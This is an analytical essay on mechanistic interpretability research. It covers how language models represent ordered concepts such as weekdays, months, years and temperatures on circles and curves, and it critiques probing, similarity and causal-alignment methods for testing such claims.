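|---|---|---|
| spring | 1 | 0 |
| summer | 0 | 1 |
| autumn | −1 | 0 |
| winter | 0 | −1 |

Each season is about 1.41 units from its two neighbours and 2 units from the opposite season. Neither reading alone is enough to tell all four seasons apart. For example, summer and winter both have 0 on the first.

### Days and months on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for such shapes in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They expected a sparse autoencoder to cover a circle with many directions, each close in angle to its neighbours, so they grouped the autoencoder's directions into clusters by cosine similarity and rebuilt the activation vectors from one cluster at a time. In GPT-2, the days, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle.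 Mistral had circles for days and months.

The researchers also scored 1,000 of GPT-2's clusters on how hard they were to split into simpler features that either vary independently or never occur together. The three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th. Lee and colleagues list circles among the counterexamples to the strong linear hypothesis, although a circle still lies in a plane defined by two directions.

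To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them questions like "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B got 29 of 49 questions about days right and 143 of 144 about months, while Mistral got 31 and 125. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10, so a model can have the circles without being able to do the calculation.

The researchers then intervened on the two larger models. To change "Monday" to "Thursday", they moved the vector to Thursday's place on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the questions. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole vector, especially for days. They also tried points inside and outside Mistral's circle and found that the model's answer depended on the point's angle.

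This supports a use claim about which day it is, but not one about the order of the days. If the seven days were scattered around the plane at random and the model had learned what each position meant, moving the vector from Monday's position to Thursday's would change the answer in the same way. To show that the arrangement matters, we need to know how the model gets from one day to another.

### How a model adds months

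Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B works out the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. It does not use the obvious alternative of starting at August and going halfway around the circle.

Their main evidence came from copying activations between questions. When they copied part of the layer 18 activations for "6+8=" into a month question, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied from "six months after August" into an addition problem, it tended to answer "14", or sometimes "114". Sums that lead to the same month stayed distinct, so a month question whose answer was March could produce 3 or 15 depending on the sum. Even when the model had answered a month question wrongly, copying its activations into an addition problem produced the right sum 63% of the time.

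The circle of months was present at the word "August" throughout. But at the last token, where the model combines the two numbers, the researchers could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, after the model had finished the addition.

The model does use circles to add, but these circles represent numbers. It places the sum on several circles at once, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The numbers 4 and 14 have the same position on the circle with period 10, but are on opposite sides of the circle with period 20. Together, the circles identify the number. Feucht and colleagues traced much of this calculation to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that part of the layer. Setting these neurons to zero reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%.

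The researchers found the directions of the number circles using only addition problems. Moving the activations along these directions also changed the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours as predicted, although they had to make the change ten times larger than the natural values. So the link between months and numbers here depends on shared directions. The model converts both to the same set of circles, so it doesn't need to compare a pattern of months with a separate pattern of numbers.

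This also explains how the interventions by Engels and colleagues could work. The model can get the month from the circle at "August" even if it never moves around that circle to find the answer. But Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions that count forwards, so the circle of months might be more directly involved in other models or questions.

### Between one day and the next

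If the circle of days represents time, points between Tuesday and Wednesday should stand for times between them. Engels and colleagues found some evidence of this in Mistral. The vector for "very early on Wednesday" was shifted towards Tuesday, and the vector for "very late on Wednesday" towards Thursday.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found similar shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but argued that they don't represent time. The shifts for clock times were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of about the same size.

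They also had the model complete sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the vector for "Wednesday" halfway to a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours (about a minute). A change of the same size along a direction outside the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours.

The points between days don't seem to represent uncertainty either. In sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", greater uncertainty moved the vector towards the centre of the circle rather than around it. When the researchers steered the model around the circle at an early layer, its later activations and output changed slowly near each day and quickly in between. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. They note that weekdays may be especially likely to give this result because there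 are only seven, and they leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work.

Gupta and colleagues also found that the arrangement of the days is more stable than their positions. In 32,799 excerpts from web pages, the vectors for the same day had a typical spread of 0.65 times the circle's radius. The researchers then replaced the day at the end of each excerpt with each of the other six. The seven vectors mostly moved together from one excerpt to another, so subtracting the average of the seven in each excerpt reduced the spread to 0.23 times the radius.

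A relational account would predict this stability, but so would a sum of features. If the rest of the sentence adds the same vector to whichever day comes last, all seven days move by the same amount and the distances between them don't change.

### Years and character counts on curves

Concepts with a beginning and an end can also lie on a curve. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) found that the smallest version of GPT-2 represents the years of the twentieth century on a curve that bends through several dimensions. Ranking the years by distance along the curve gave a Spearman correlation of over 0.99 with their true order, where 1 means the two rankings are identical.

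Recent years were further apart along the curve than early ones, and the distances fitted a logarithmic scale of years before 2019, when GPT-2 came out. On this scale, 1990 and 1999 are almost five times as far apart as 1900 and 1909. The correlation between the scale and the distances was 0.99, but Modell and colleagues chose the scale after finding that equal spacing did not fit. The fit would be more convincing if the same scale also predicted the spacing in models released in other years.

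They suggest that the curve bends so that later layers can read more from it with a single direction. Suppose that early, middle and late years lie at 0, 0.5 and 1 on a straight line. Multiplying these numbers by a weight can never give the middle years the highest value. Adding the square of each number as a second coordinate gives (0, 0), (0.5, 0.25) and (1, 1). Four times the first coordinate minus four times the second is then 0, 1 and 0, which picks out the middle years.

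Modell and colleagues did not intervene on the curve, but *The World Inside Neural Networks*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes an intervention on a much simpler network. Goodfire's researchers trained it to predict the next image of a car driving in a valley, and found that it represented the car's positions as points on a curve in its activation space. When they moved the activation vector along the curve, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly up and down the hill. When they moved the vector in a straight line between two points on the curve, the image became garbled or the car jumped to another place. The network evidently uses positions on the curve, but this experiment doesn't show that it compares two positions.

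Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence of a comparison in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. They studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts when to start a new line in fixed-width text. The model must track how many characters are already on the line and compare this with how many fit. It represents character counts on curves, and attention heads "twist" these curves to estimate how much space is left. Cowley and colleagues describe this as aligning two distant curves before comparing them.

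Alignment would help because an attention head compares vectors by their dot product. Suppose the number of characters used so far lies on an arc in one plane, and the line width lies on an arc in an orthogonal plane. The dot product between any two points on different arcs is then zero, so it carries no information. If the head rotates both arcs into the same plane, with equal counts in the same place, the dot product is largest when the line is full.

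The model then arranges its estimates of the remaining space and the next word's length at right angles, so that a single linear reading can decide whether to break the line. If there is room for 8 characters and the next word has 9, subtracting 8 from 9 gives 1, and a positive result means a new line. Gurnee and colleagues confirmed their account with interventions and found character sequences that disrupt the counting like a visual illusion.

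This is closer to the relational account than the circle of weekdays is, because the output depends on how two positions compare. But an attention head aligns the curves with linear maps, so the case also supports the map-based account. The two quantities are of the same kind, and the model has to compare them constantly. We might not expect the same of boiling water and 100 °C, which have much less in common.

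### How to compare two domains

Cowley and colleagues tested whether such matches are common between distant domains. They adapted representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. It measures all the distances within each domain and checks whether the two sets agree, rather than comparing vectors from different domains directly. They applied it to differences between concepts, which they call moves. The move from icy water to boiling water is the vector for "boiling water" minus the vector for "icy water". Subtracting removes whatever the two concepts share, such as being water.

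Suppose that, along two directions, icy water is at (0, 0), warm water at (4, 0) and boiling water at (4, 3). Along two other directions, at right angles to these, 1 °C is at (0, 0), 35 °C at (12, 0) and 100 °C at (12, 5). There are three moves in each domain. We measure how different two moves are by their cosine distance, which is 1 minus their cosine similarity:

| Pair of moves | Distance for water | Distance for Celsius |
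|---|---|---|
| icy to warm, warm to boiling | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| warm to boiling, icy to boiling | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| icy to warm, icy to boiling | 0.20 | 0.08 |

The distances differ in size but come in the same order, so their Spearman correlation is 1. This is the second-order isomorphism that Shepard and Chipman described. Every water move has a cosine similarity of zero with every Celsius move, so the two domains share no direction.

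To estimate how high the correlation would be by chance, we shuffle the labels in one domain and calculate it again. For example, if we match icy water with 35 °C and warm water with 1 °C, the move from icy to warm corresponds to the move from 35 °C to 1 °C, and the correlation falls to 0.5. There are six ways to match three temperatures with three kinds of water. Three of them, including the correct one, give a correlation of 1 and the other three give 0.5, so the average is 0.75.

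A perfect correlation is therefore weak evidence in this example. The average is well above zero because the moves are not independent. The move from icy to boiling is always the sum of the other two, whatever the labels are. The scores from all the shuffles form the permutation null, and a real score counts as evidence only if it is higher than nearly all of them. With more concepts there are more possible shuffles, so a high score is harder to get by chance.

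### Water and temperature

Cowley and colleagues first applied the method to Google's small model gemma-2-2b-it. For each concept, they took 72 prompts and paired each with two responses, one involving the concept and one without it. Another language model wrote the responses for the water words, and the researchers used fixed templates for the temperatures. They computed a steering vector for each concept from the difference between the two sets of responses. The water texts contained no numerical temperatures, and the temperature texts contained no water words.

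They used 18 expressions for water in three series, each ordered by temperature. One ran from ice to steam, another from hail to steam, and the third from icy water to boiling water. Steam belonged to two of them. Leaving out two pairs with equal temperatures, this gave 49 moves from colder to warmer, which they matched with moves between temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. These are the results at layer 10:

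| | Celsius | Fahrenheit |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two sets of distances | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Average after shuffling | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 95th percentile after shuffling | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Mean cosine similarity of matching moves | 0.07 | 0.08 |

The correlation was above the 95th percentile at all nine layers tested and highest at layers 4 and 5, but matching moves were nearly at right angles to each other. Cowley and colleagues conclude that the agreement comes mostly from how the moves are arranged rather than from a direction for "warmer" that both domains share.

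The 0.07 is less negligible than it looks, because the moves within each domain aren't very similar either. The average cosine similarity was 0.16 between two water moves and 0.24 between two Celsius moves. If both domains had the same single direction for "warmer" and all other variation was random, matching moves would have a cosine similarity of about √(0.16 × 0.24), or 0.20. The measured value is roughly a third of this, so the two domains don't completely share a single direction, but they may partly share one. The researchers didn't report this cosine similarity after shuffling, so we can't tell whether 0.07 is above chance.

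They also used a sparse autoencoder to look for shared features, comparing the 20 that responded most strongly to each concept. Overall, matching concepts had barely more of these features in common than other pairs. "Boiling water" and 100 °C had none in common. Ice, hail, snow, frost and sleet each shared a feature for winter weather with their temperatures, and six of the seven expressions like "warm water" shared a general feature for temperature measurements with theirs.

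This check can rule out a prominent shared feature, but not a weak one outside the top 20. An autoencoder may also give neighbouring parts of a curve separate features. Goodfire describes a curve of words that sound alike, which an autoencoder split into features such as "words beginning with 'Port'". None of these features showed that the words were related by sound. If hot water and high temperatures lay on different parts of a similar curve, they could be related without sharing any of the features on the list.

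The vectors for numbers may also not represent temperatures properly. Cowley and colleagues steered the model with each vector and had another language model rate the resulting text from 0 to 2. Across layers, average scores ranged from 1.09 to 1.70 for the water vectors, but only from 0.19 to 0.50 for the Celsius vectors and 0.12 to 0.34 for the Fahrenheit vectors. Many of the numerical vectors therefore failed to make the model write about the right temperature. Removing the weakest fifth of the pairs did not change the result at layer 10, so the agreement doesn't depend on the worst vectors, but most of the remaining vectors were also weak.

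The texts for different temperatures were also identical except for the number. The correlation was already 0.56 at layer 0, before the model had done much processing, so part of the agreement may come from how the numbers are written. The minus signs on the Celsius temperatures for ice, hail, snow and frost can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation was just as high in Fahrenheit, where none of these temperatures is negative. But in both scales only the hottest temperatures have three digits (steam and boiling water in Celsius, and also hot water in Fahrenheit), which might be enough to separate them from the rest.

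### Would any two ordered series agree?

The permutation null compares the correct matching with random ones. It can show that the order of the temperatures matters, but it can't show that the model has linked water to temperature, because two unrelated series could agree just as well.

Suppose a model places the school years on an arc, 20 degrees apart, and a set of chilli sauces, ordered by strength, on another arc, 10 degrees apart. The direction of a move between two points on an arc depends only on where the middle of the move is. The move from the first school year to the second is therefore at an angle of 40 degrees to the move from the third to the fourth, and the corresponding angle for the sauces is 20 degrees. All the other angles are halved too, so the distances between moves come in the same order and the Spearman correlation is 1. With enough items, most shuffles would score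 lower, and the result would be significant even though the model had learned nothing about how the sauces relate to the school years.

A good control would match the water words with an unrelated ordered series, such as ages or prices, using the same ranking. If the correlation were still about 0.6, shared order would be enough to explain it. Cowley and colleagues include no such control in their main experiments or appendices.

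The two domains would still have similar arrangements in that case, and a model could use a simple map to get from one to the other. But that wouldn't show that the model had arranged them this way because it had learned that water boils at 100 °C, since each domain could produce a smooth curve on its own. Goodfire attributes the circle of months to people writing about neighbouring months in similar contexts, and the same explanation could apply to neighbouring temperatures.

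### Metaphors and professions

Cowley and colleagues also tested three metaphors, two of which have no obvious order. "Importance is size" matches nine sizes with nine degrees of importance, such as "tiny" with "negligible". "Argument is war" has 11 pairs, including "attack" with "criticise", and "ideas are food" has 12, including "digest" with "comprehend". The texts for "attack" were about armed assaults and those for "digest" were about bodies breaking down food, so the metaphors never appeared. In Gemma, the correlations for all three were significantly above chance at each of the four layers tested.

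The objection about ordered series applies even more strongly to "importance is size", because the researchers told the model that wrote the texts which words were next to each other on each scale, for instance that the nearest neighbours of "small" were "tiny" and "medium-sized". Without this instruction, the model had tended to describe both "sizable" and "colossal" things as "massive". The instructions for each scale never mentioned the other, but they may have helped to put both in order.

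"Argument is war" is better evidence, since shared order can't easily explain it. But the paired words mostly match in grammar as well as meaning. "Attack" and "criticise" can both be verbs, and "weapon" and "evidence" are both nouns. If the model separates actions from things in a similar way in both domains, the correct matching will do better than a random one that pairs actions with things. Shuffling actions only among actions, and things only among things, would show how much of the agreement depends on the metaphor.

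"Ideas are food" is the weakest of the three. At layer 10, it lost significance when the researchers removed one pair, "swallow" and "accept", for which steering had failed completely. "Argument is war" remained significant at every layer after they removed the worst 30% of pairs.

Comparing the concepts themselves instead of the changes between them still showed the agreement for temperature and for "importance is size", but not for the other two metaphors in Gemma. Cowley and colleagues take this as a sign that the agreement lies in the changes they were interested in, such as hot to cold, and not in the rest of the concepts' meaning.

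They also tested five professions, with six roles in each. For example, a doctor has a patient and works in a clinic, and a lawyer has a client and works in a law firm. The professions are closer to a classic analogy than the metaphors are, because the same relations connect the roles in each profession. Yet only 2 of the 10 pairs of professions had arrangements that agreed significantly more than expected by chance.

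The results for shared directions were the opposite. At layer 10 in Gemma, the average cosine similarity of matching moves was above the 95th percentile after shuffling for all three metaphors and for every pair of professions:

| Comparison | Cosine similarity of matching moves | 95th percentile after shuffling | Arrangements agree above chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| importance is size | 0.23 | 0.12 | yes |
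| argument is war | 0.12 | 0.08 | yes |
| ideas are food | 0.11 | 0.07 | yes |
| professions (average of 10 pairs) | 0.36 | 0.20 | 2 of 10 pairs |

The move from doctor to patient is partly the same as the move from lawyer to client, as in the older work on word vectors. This shared direction explains more about the professions than the arrangement does. The metaphors also have shared directions, though weak ones, so the arrangement can't be the only thing that connects the two domains.

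Cowley and colleagues suggest that the test failed for the professions because they are too similar to one another. The vectors for two different professions had an average cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.78, only slightly less than the 0.84 to 0.87 within a single profession. Other similarities between the professions might hide the effect of the analogy. This explanation is plausible, but it limits the hypothesis. If arrangements match reliably only between distant domains, we need to know in advance how distant they must be, or we can explain away any failure by saying the domains were too close.

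The method was also less sensitive for the professions, because six roles allow only 720 shuffles and 15 moves per profession. The correlations were high, from 0.77 to 0.92, but shuffling the roles often produced correlations nearly as high. So these results are weak evidence against a match.

Cowley and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only a correlation between domains. To show that a model uses the match, they would need to trace the computation that compares the two domains, as Gurnee and colleagues did for character counts. The results from Cowley and colleagues are evidence about condition 1 of the formal version of the hypothesis, but they don't test condition 2.

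They also speculate about why the curves in language models bend through so many dimensions. The arrangement of water words might have to match temperatures in one respect and the seasons in another, and no flat arrangement could satisfy all such requirements. This explanation is compatible with the one from Modell and colleagues, that extra dimensions make more information available to later layers. Neither group has tested the two explanations against each other.

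### Do different models converge?

Cowley and colleagues repeated their experiments in two models with 32 billion parameters, OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct and Qwen3-32B. The results for temperature, "importance is size" and "argument is war" were significant at every layer tested. "Ideas are food" was significant at two of four layers in OLMo and three of four in Qwen. Again, only two or three pairs of professions agreed.

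This makes it unlikely that the agreement is peculiar to Gemma. But the researchers used the same texts to compute the vectors for all three models, so anything misleading in the texts could have affected every model in the same way. They also compared domains only within each model. Water moves might match temperature moves within Gemma and within OLMo without Gemma's water moves matching OLMo's.

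Researchers disagree more broadly about whether different models arrange the same concepts in similar ways. In 2024, Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that models tend to converge on similar representations. In 2026, Gröger, Wen and Brbić proposed an alternative they call an Aristotelian view. Cowley and colleagues suggest that the two positions can be reconciled if relations determine arrangements. Models trained on similar data learn similar relations, so they should arrange strongly related concepts in similar ways, but each model could place unrelated concepts differently. Cowley and colleagues interpret Gröger and colleagues' findings as close to this pattern.

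Cowley and colleagues predict that distant but related concepts, such as boiling water and 100 °C, will converge across models once a method can separate them from unrelated ones. This prediction goes beyond their data, and it would be wrong if the relative positions of water and temperature words varied between models as much as those of water words and words for musical instruments.

Even if the prediction succeeded, we couldn't tell whether the explanation was arrangement or shared features, because the distances could follow from the features, as with the tree of animals. If two models represented each concept with the same features at the same strengths, and the feature directions within each model were at right angles to one another, the distances between concepts would be the same in both models. This would be true even if the models had no directions in common.

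## Why is the hypothesis hard to falsify?

If the arrangements of water words and temperatures had not matched, the relational account would probably have survived. Its defenders could have said that the match was at another layer, or in a part of the vectors that Cowley and colleagues had not isolated. An equally serious problem is that a match can appear even when the network doesn't represent the relation at all.

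Philosophers and interpretability researchers have raised both problems about structural representation, probes and causal analysis. Their objections also apply to the relation-representation hypothesis, though they weren't discussing it by name.

### Four vectors can match any four items

Bertrand Russell held that we know only the structure of the physical world. In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman objected that this would be almost no knowledge, because we can find any structure we like in any collection with the right number of members. Williams cites this as an early case of a worry that has since come up in several debates.

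The argument also applies to activation vectors. Suppose we rank four cheeses by smell and pair each cheese with the vector for an unrelated sentence. In the loosest sense, a relation between vectors is any list of ordered pairs of them. Four vectors form 16 ordered pairs, counting each vector with itself, and each pair is either on the list or not, so there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible relations. One of these mirrors "is smellier than", and every other relation among the cheeses also has one that mirrors it.

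This is why the formal version requires us to choose the relation between vectors in advance. Suppose we allow only "is less than *t* units from". Four vectors have six distances between them, so raising *t* from zero gives at most seven different relations. Four items can be related in pairs in 64 ways if the relation always holds in both directions, so most of these have no match. If we also fix *t*, only one relation is left.

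It is easier to justify giving distance this special status in neural networks than in the physical world, because we know what a network's later layers compute. An attention head takes dot products, so it can respond to angles and lengths, but nothing in the network responds to an arbitrary list of pairs. Russell would have struggled to justify the same choice for the physical world without claiming to know more than its structure.

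Nicholas Shea answers that a correspondence has to be exploitable, meaning that the system can use it to succeed at some task. Williams applies this to language models as two requirements: later processing must respond to the relation between the internal states (condition 2 of the formal version), and the system's success must depend on how closely this relation matches the one outside. For example, distances in the activity of a frog's brain might by chance mirror the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the frog's brain responds to the distances in its own activity, their match with the asteroids doesn't explain how the frog catches flies.

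To apply the second requirement, we need to know what counts as success. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would be wrong if its task was to name the capital, but right if its task was to predict what people write. To determine which task the model has, Williams would look at how it was trained. Training on text alone rewards probable continuations, while training on human ratings can also reward true ones.

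We could then compare rival correspondences directly. People probably mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, so the pattern of mentions differs from the pattern of capitals. Williams suggests adjusting a layer's vectors to fit one pattern or the other more closely and checking which change improves the model more.

A 2023 study by Chen and colleagues did part of this. They found directions for latitude and longitude in two language models and pushed the vectors for cities away from their true coordinates, which made the models much worse at naming each city's country. Williams notes that both models had trained only on text, so the researchers should have scored the answers by how probable they were rather than whether they were true. The researchers also didn't test whether the vectors correspond to something else instead, such as which place names appear together.

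Newman's argument does little to undermine a claim that passes these tests, because hardly any of the 65,536 relations would affect a network's output, let alone improve it. But the second requirement also lets defenders choose how to describe the task. If they choose after seeing the results, they can pick a description under which their correspondence explains the network's success.

### Probes can find structure that is not there

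Fixing the relation doesn't help much if we can still choose the direction along which to measure it. Suppose a model's vectors have 4,096 entries and we want to know whether it ranks 100 cheeses by smell. As long as no cheese's vector is a weighted sum of the others, some direction puts them in the right order, but there is also a direction for every other order, including alphabetical. We can see why with the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Their readings along any direction are that direction's three entries, so we can make them whatever we want.

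Similarly, a matrix like the one in Hewitt and Manning's structural probe could arrange 100 such vectors into any tree, so it matters that the same matrix had to work for every sentence.

Testing on new sentences removes much of this freedom, but the new sentences contain many of the same words. A probe could learn that "dog" is a noun and "chased" is a verb without using anything the network had learned about grammar. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition, and training the same kind of probe on these labels. The network can't have learned the random labels, so Hewitt and Liang reasoned that any success must come from the probe. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real parts of speech minus its accuracy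 on the random ones.

They did the same for a relation between words, in which the probe had to find the word that each word depends on. In the random version, each word in the vocabulary always pointed to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. These are their results for the first layer of ELMo:

| Task | Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
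| part of speech | linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| part of speech | one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| dependency | bilinear | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| dependency | one hidden layer | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |

A bilinear probe compares two vectors through a single matrix, while a probe with a hidden layer can learn non-linear rules. The probe with a hidden layer was slightly better at finding the invented links than the real ones, so its 92.3% accuracy is very weak evidence about ELMo. Smaller probes were more selective. For parts of speech, cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 neurons to 10 raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points.

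Selectivity can also be hard to interpret. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probing method scored 74.5% on randomly assigned parts of speech, only 19.8 points below its score on the real ones. This would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although another test had suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions whether success on random labels comes from the probe alone. To recall that "dog" counts as a preposition, a probe first has to recognise the word "dog" from its activation vector. Vectors that make words easy to recognise will therefore make the random task easier.

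A probe can also detect information in a network's vectors that the network doesn't need for its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some were trained only on past-tense sentences, so tense could not help them with the task. A probe could still read the tense of new sentences from one such network with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of text in mixed tenses.

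Much of this information came from the ready-made word vectors that the networks started with. When they started with random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell to about 63%, still above the 50% expected by chance. In an artificial task with strings of letters, Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter "c" at random, and a probe could still detect it well above chance. The probes had found information that the networks kept but didn't need. An intervention is a better test than selectivity, which measures only what the probe contributes and so can't detect this problem.

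The simplest way to stop a probe from learning the task is to use an untrained measure instead. A comparison of distances, like the one between water words and temperatures, has no weights to adjust, so it can't memorise labels. But whole vectors contain many things at once, so an untrained measure can miss a relation that a probe would find, as cosine similarity did with Diera and Scherp's synonyms and antonyms. A probe can also produce a relation that the network never represented.

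Both kinds of measure need shuffled controls. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) describes a version for geographical relations. The researchers shuffled the answers ten times, trained a probe on each shuffled set and calculated how much smaller the error was with the real answers. For example, if a probe placed cities 600 km from their true positions on average, and the probes trained on shuffled answers were 2,400 km out, the reduction would be

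1 − 600/2,400 = 0.75

where 0 means no better than shuffled answers and 1 means no error.

Shuffling the labels is a useful control only if a probe can still use the possible shortcuts afterwards. Barez and colleagues treat high selectivity as a sign that the vectors encode a property, but selectivity can also be high because the probe uses a shortcut that the control has removed. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, predicted whether patching in an activation vector from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by recognising the position. One control therefore shuffled the labels only among vectors from the same position, which kept that shortcut available. All 50 probes in the main results beat this control, by an average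 of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

The same reasoning applies to tests that involve no training, such as the one where random categories had the same right angles as real ones, or the one that shuffled the temperatures. A fair control for the cheeses would preserve any other properties that might put them in order, such as their price or how often people write about them.

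### Flexible maps can fit almost any algorithm

Interventions can also mislead, even though they test what a network does and so seem to avoid the weaknesses of probes. To intervene on "these two items match", a researcher first has to decide which part of the activation vector represents it. If the method for deciding this is flexible enough, almost any interpretation can pass the test.

Philosophers faced a similar problem about computers. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes an early view that a physical system carries out a computation if we can map its states onto those of the computation. Critics argued that this was too easy to satisfy. The paper's alternative is causal abstraction, which requires interventions on the system to have the same effects as matching interventions on the computation. The paper warns that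 this could still allow too many claims about representation if we are too lenient about which maps to accept.

In a standard test task about relations between items, a network sees two pairs of items and must answer yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no otherwise. One algorithm for this works out whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. Given "duck, duck, frog, newt", it finds a match in the first pair but not in the second, so it answers no. Given "duck, newt, frog, frog", it finds no match in the first pair. If we copy this value into the first run, the algorithm has "no match" for both pairs, and its answer changes to yes.

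To do the same to a network, researchers use an alignment map to turn the activation vector into a new list of numbers, and they reserve some of these for "the first pair matches". They copy the reserved numbers from one run into another, apply the map in reverse and let the network finish. Interchange intervention accuracy is how often the network then gives the same answer as the algorithm.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that, with no limit on the alignment map, we can align any algorithm for a task perfectly with any network, provided that:

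- the possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are
- different inputs always produce different activation vectors, at every layer
- at every layer, each possible answer has some activation vector that produces it
- the network has enough layers and neurons to fit the steps of the algorithm
- the network solves the task.

The proof works by turning the map into a lookup table. Each input has its own activation vector, so the map can identify the input from its vector and look up what the algorithm would compute. Copying values between runs creates combinations that no single input would produce. The map sends each of these to a spare activation vector that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. There are always enough spare vectors, because there are uncountably many vectors and only countably many combinations. The alignment would therefore be perfect even if the network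 were doing something completely different from the algorithm.

Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting, so they also tested maps that a researcher might actually train. In a small network that had learned the matching task, non-linear maps were close to perfectly accurate at every layer. Linear maps did much worse at the third layer than at the earlier ones, so a researcher who used only linear maps might conclude that the network no longer had separate records of whether each pair matched. The most flexible maps reached over 80% accuracy even in an untrained network with random weights.

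They then tried sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm first works out the order in which the names repeat. Non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with language models of four sizes, including two that never learned the task. In all four, the alignment was perfect before any training. In the largest model, the most flexible map gave almost perfect alignment throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. Linear maps gave close to perfect alignment only at the end of training, roughly in line with the model's performance on the task.

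The flexible maps had limits. For one other algorithm for the matching task, accuracy stayed at around 50% with every kind of map, which Sutter and colleagues attributed to the non-linear maps not being flexible enough. Accuracy was also low when they trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another. Testing on new items is therefore a useful protection in practice, even though the theorem applies to all inputs.

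The usual reply is to allow only linear maps, and the relational account has its own reason to do this. The linear maps in these experiments could only rotate or reflect the space, so they preserved every distance and angle. A non-linear map can move the vectors into any arrangement, so a successful alignment through one would give no evidence of how they were arranged in the network.

This reply assumes that distances and angles are what matter, which is part of what we wanted to test. Sutter and colleagues raise the same difficulty for the linear representation hypothesis. Their results with linear maps led them to lean towards the hypothesis, but they admit they can't formally justify the preference. The linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too could learn part of the task.

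Distances also depend on arbitrary facts about a network, such as the scale of a neuron's values. Suppose three vectors are at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 3), so the first is closer to the second than to the third. In many networks, we can halve all the values of the second neuron and double the weights that later layers apply to it without changing the output. The third vector is now at (0, 1.5), so the first is closer to the third than to the second. To justify a measure of distance, we would need to show that it reflects how later layers use the vectors.

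*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) restricts the maps further by requiring those between activations and outputs to be linear and never make a vector longer. But *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linearity alone is not enough, because even a linear alignment map can link features that have no causal connection in the network and make them behave like the variable the researcher was looking for. In one task, a somewhat more flexible map let the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. Such a result doesn't prove that the real variable is absent, because the network might represent it non-linearly.

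### Changing the claim after a failed test

A defender of the relational account can respond to a failed test by blaming the way the researchers carried it out. Suppose someone claims that a model represents how closely related animals are by how close their vectors are, and predicts that "dog" will be closer to "wolf" than to "cat". At the layer we test, dog is at (2, 4), wolf at (3, 6) and cat at (4, 4). The outcome depends on how we measure closeness:

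| Measure | Dog and wolf | Dog and cat | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| distance between whole vectors | 2.24 | 2.00 | fails |
| cosine similarity | 1.00 | 0.95 | succeeds |
| distance on the first entry | 1 | 2 | succeeds |
| distance on the second entry | 2 | 0 | fails |

If we measured the distance between whole vectors, the defender can say that length is irrelevant and that we should have used cosine similarity. The defender can also say that the first entry might be the subspace for ancestry and the second might concern something else. Another option is to keep the original measure and change the relation. Dogs and cats both live with people, so perhaps closeness represents domestication, and the result would then support the hypothesis. If none of this works, the defender can look for the relation in other layers.

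Each of these suggestions is reasonable by itself, and some would be correct, but the defender can keep making them until one succeeds. With 32 layers and two measures, there are 64 tests. If the tests were independent and each had a 5% chance of succeeding by luck, the chance of at least one success would be 96%. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the real figure would be lower, but it could still be far above 5%.

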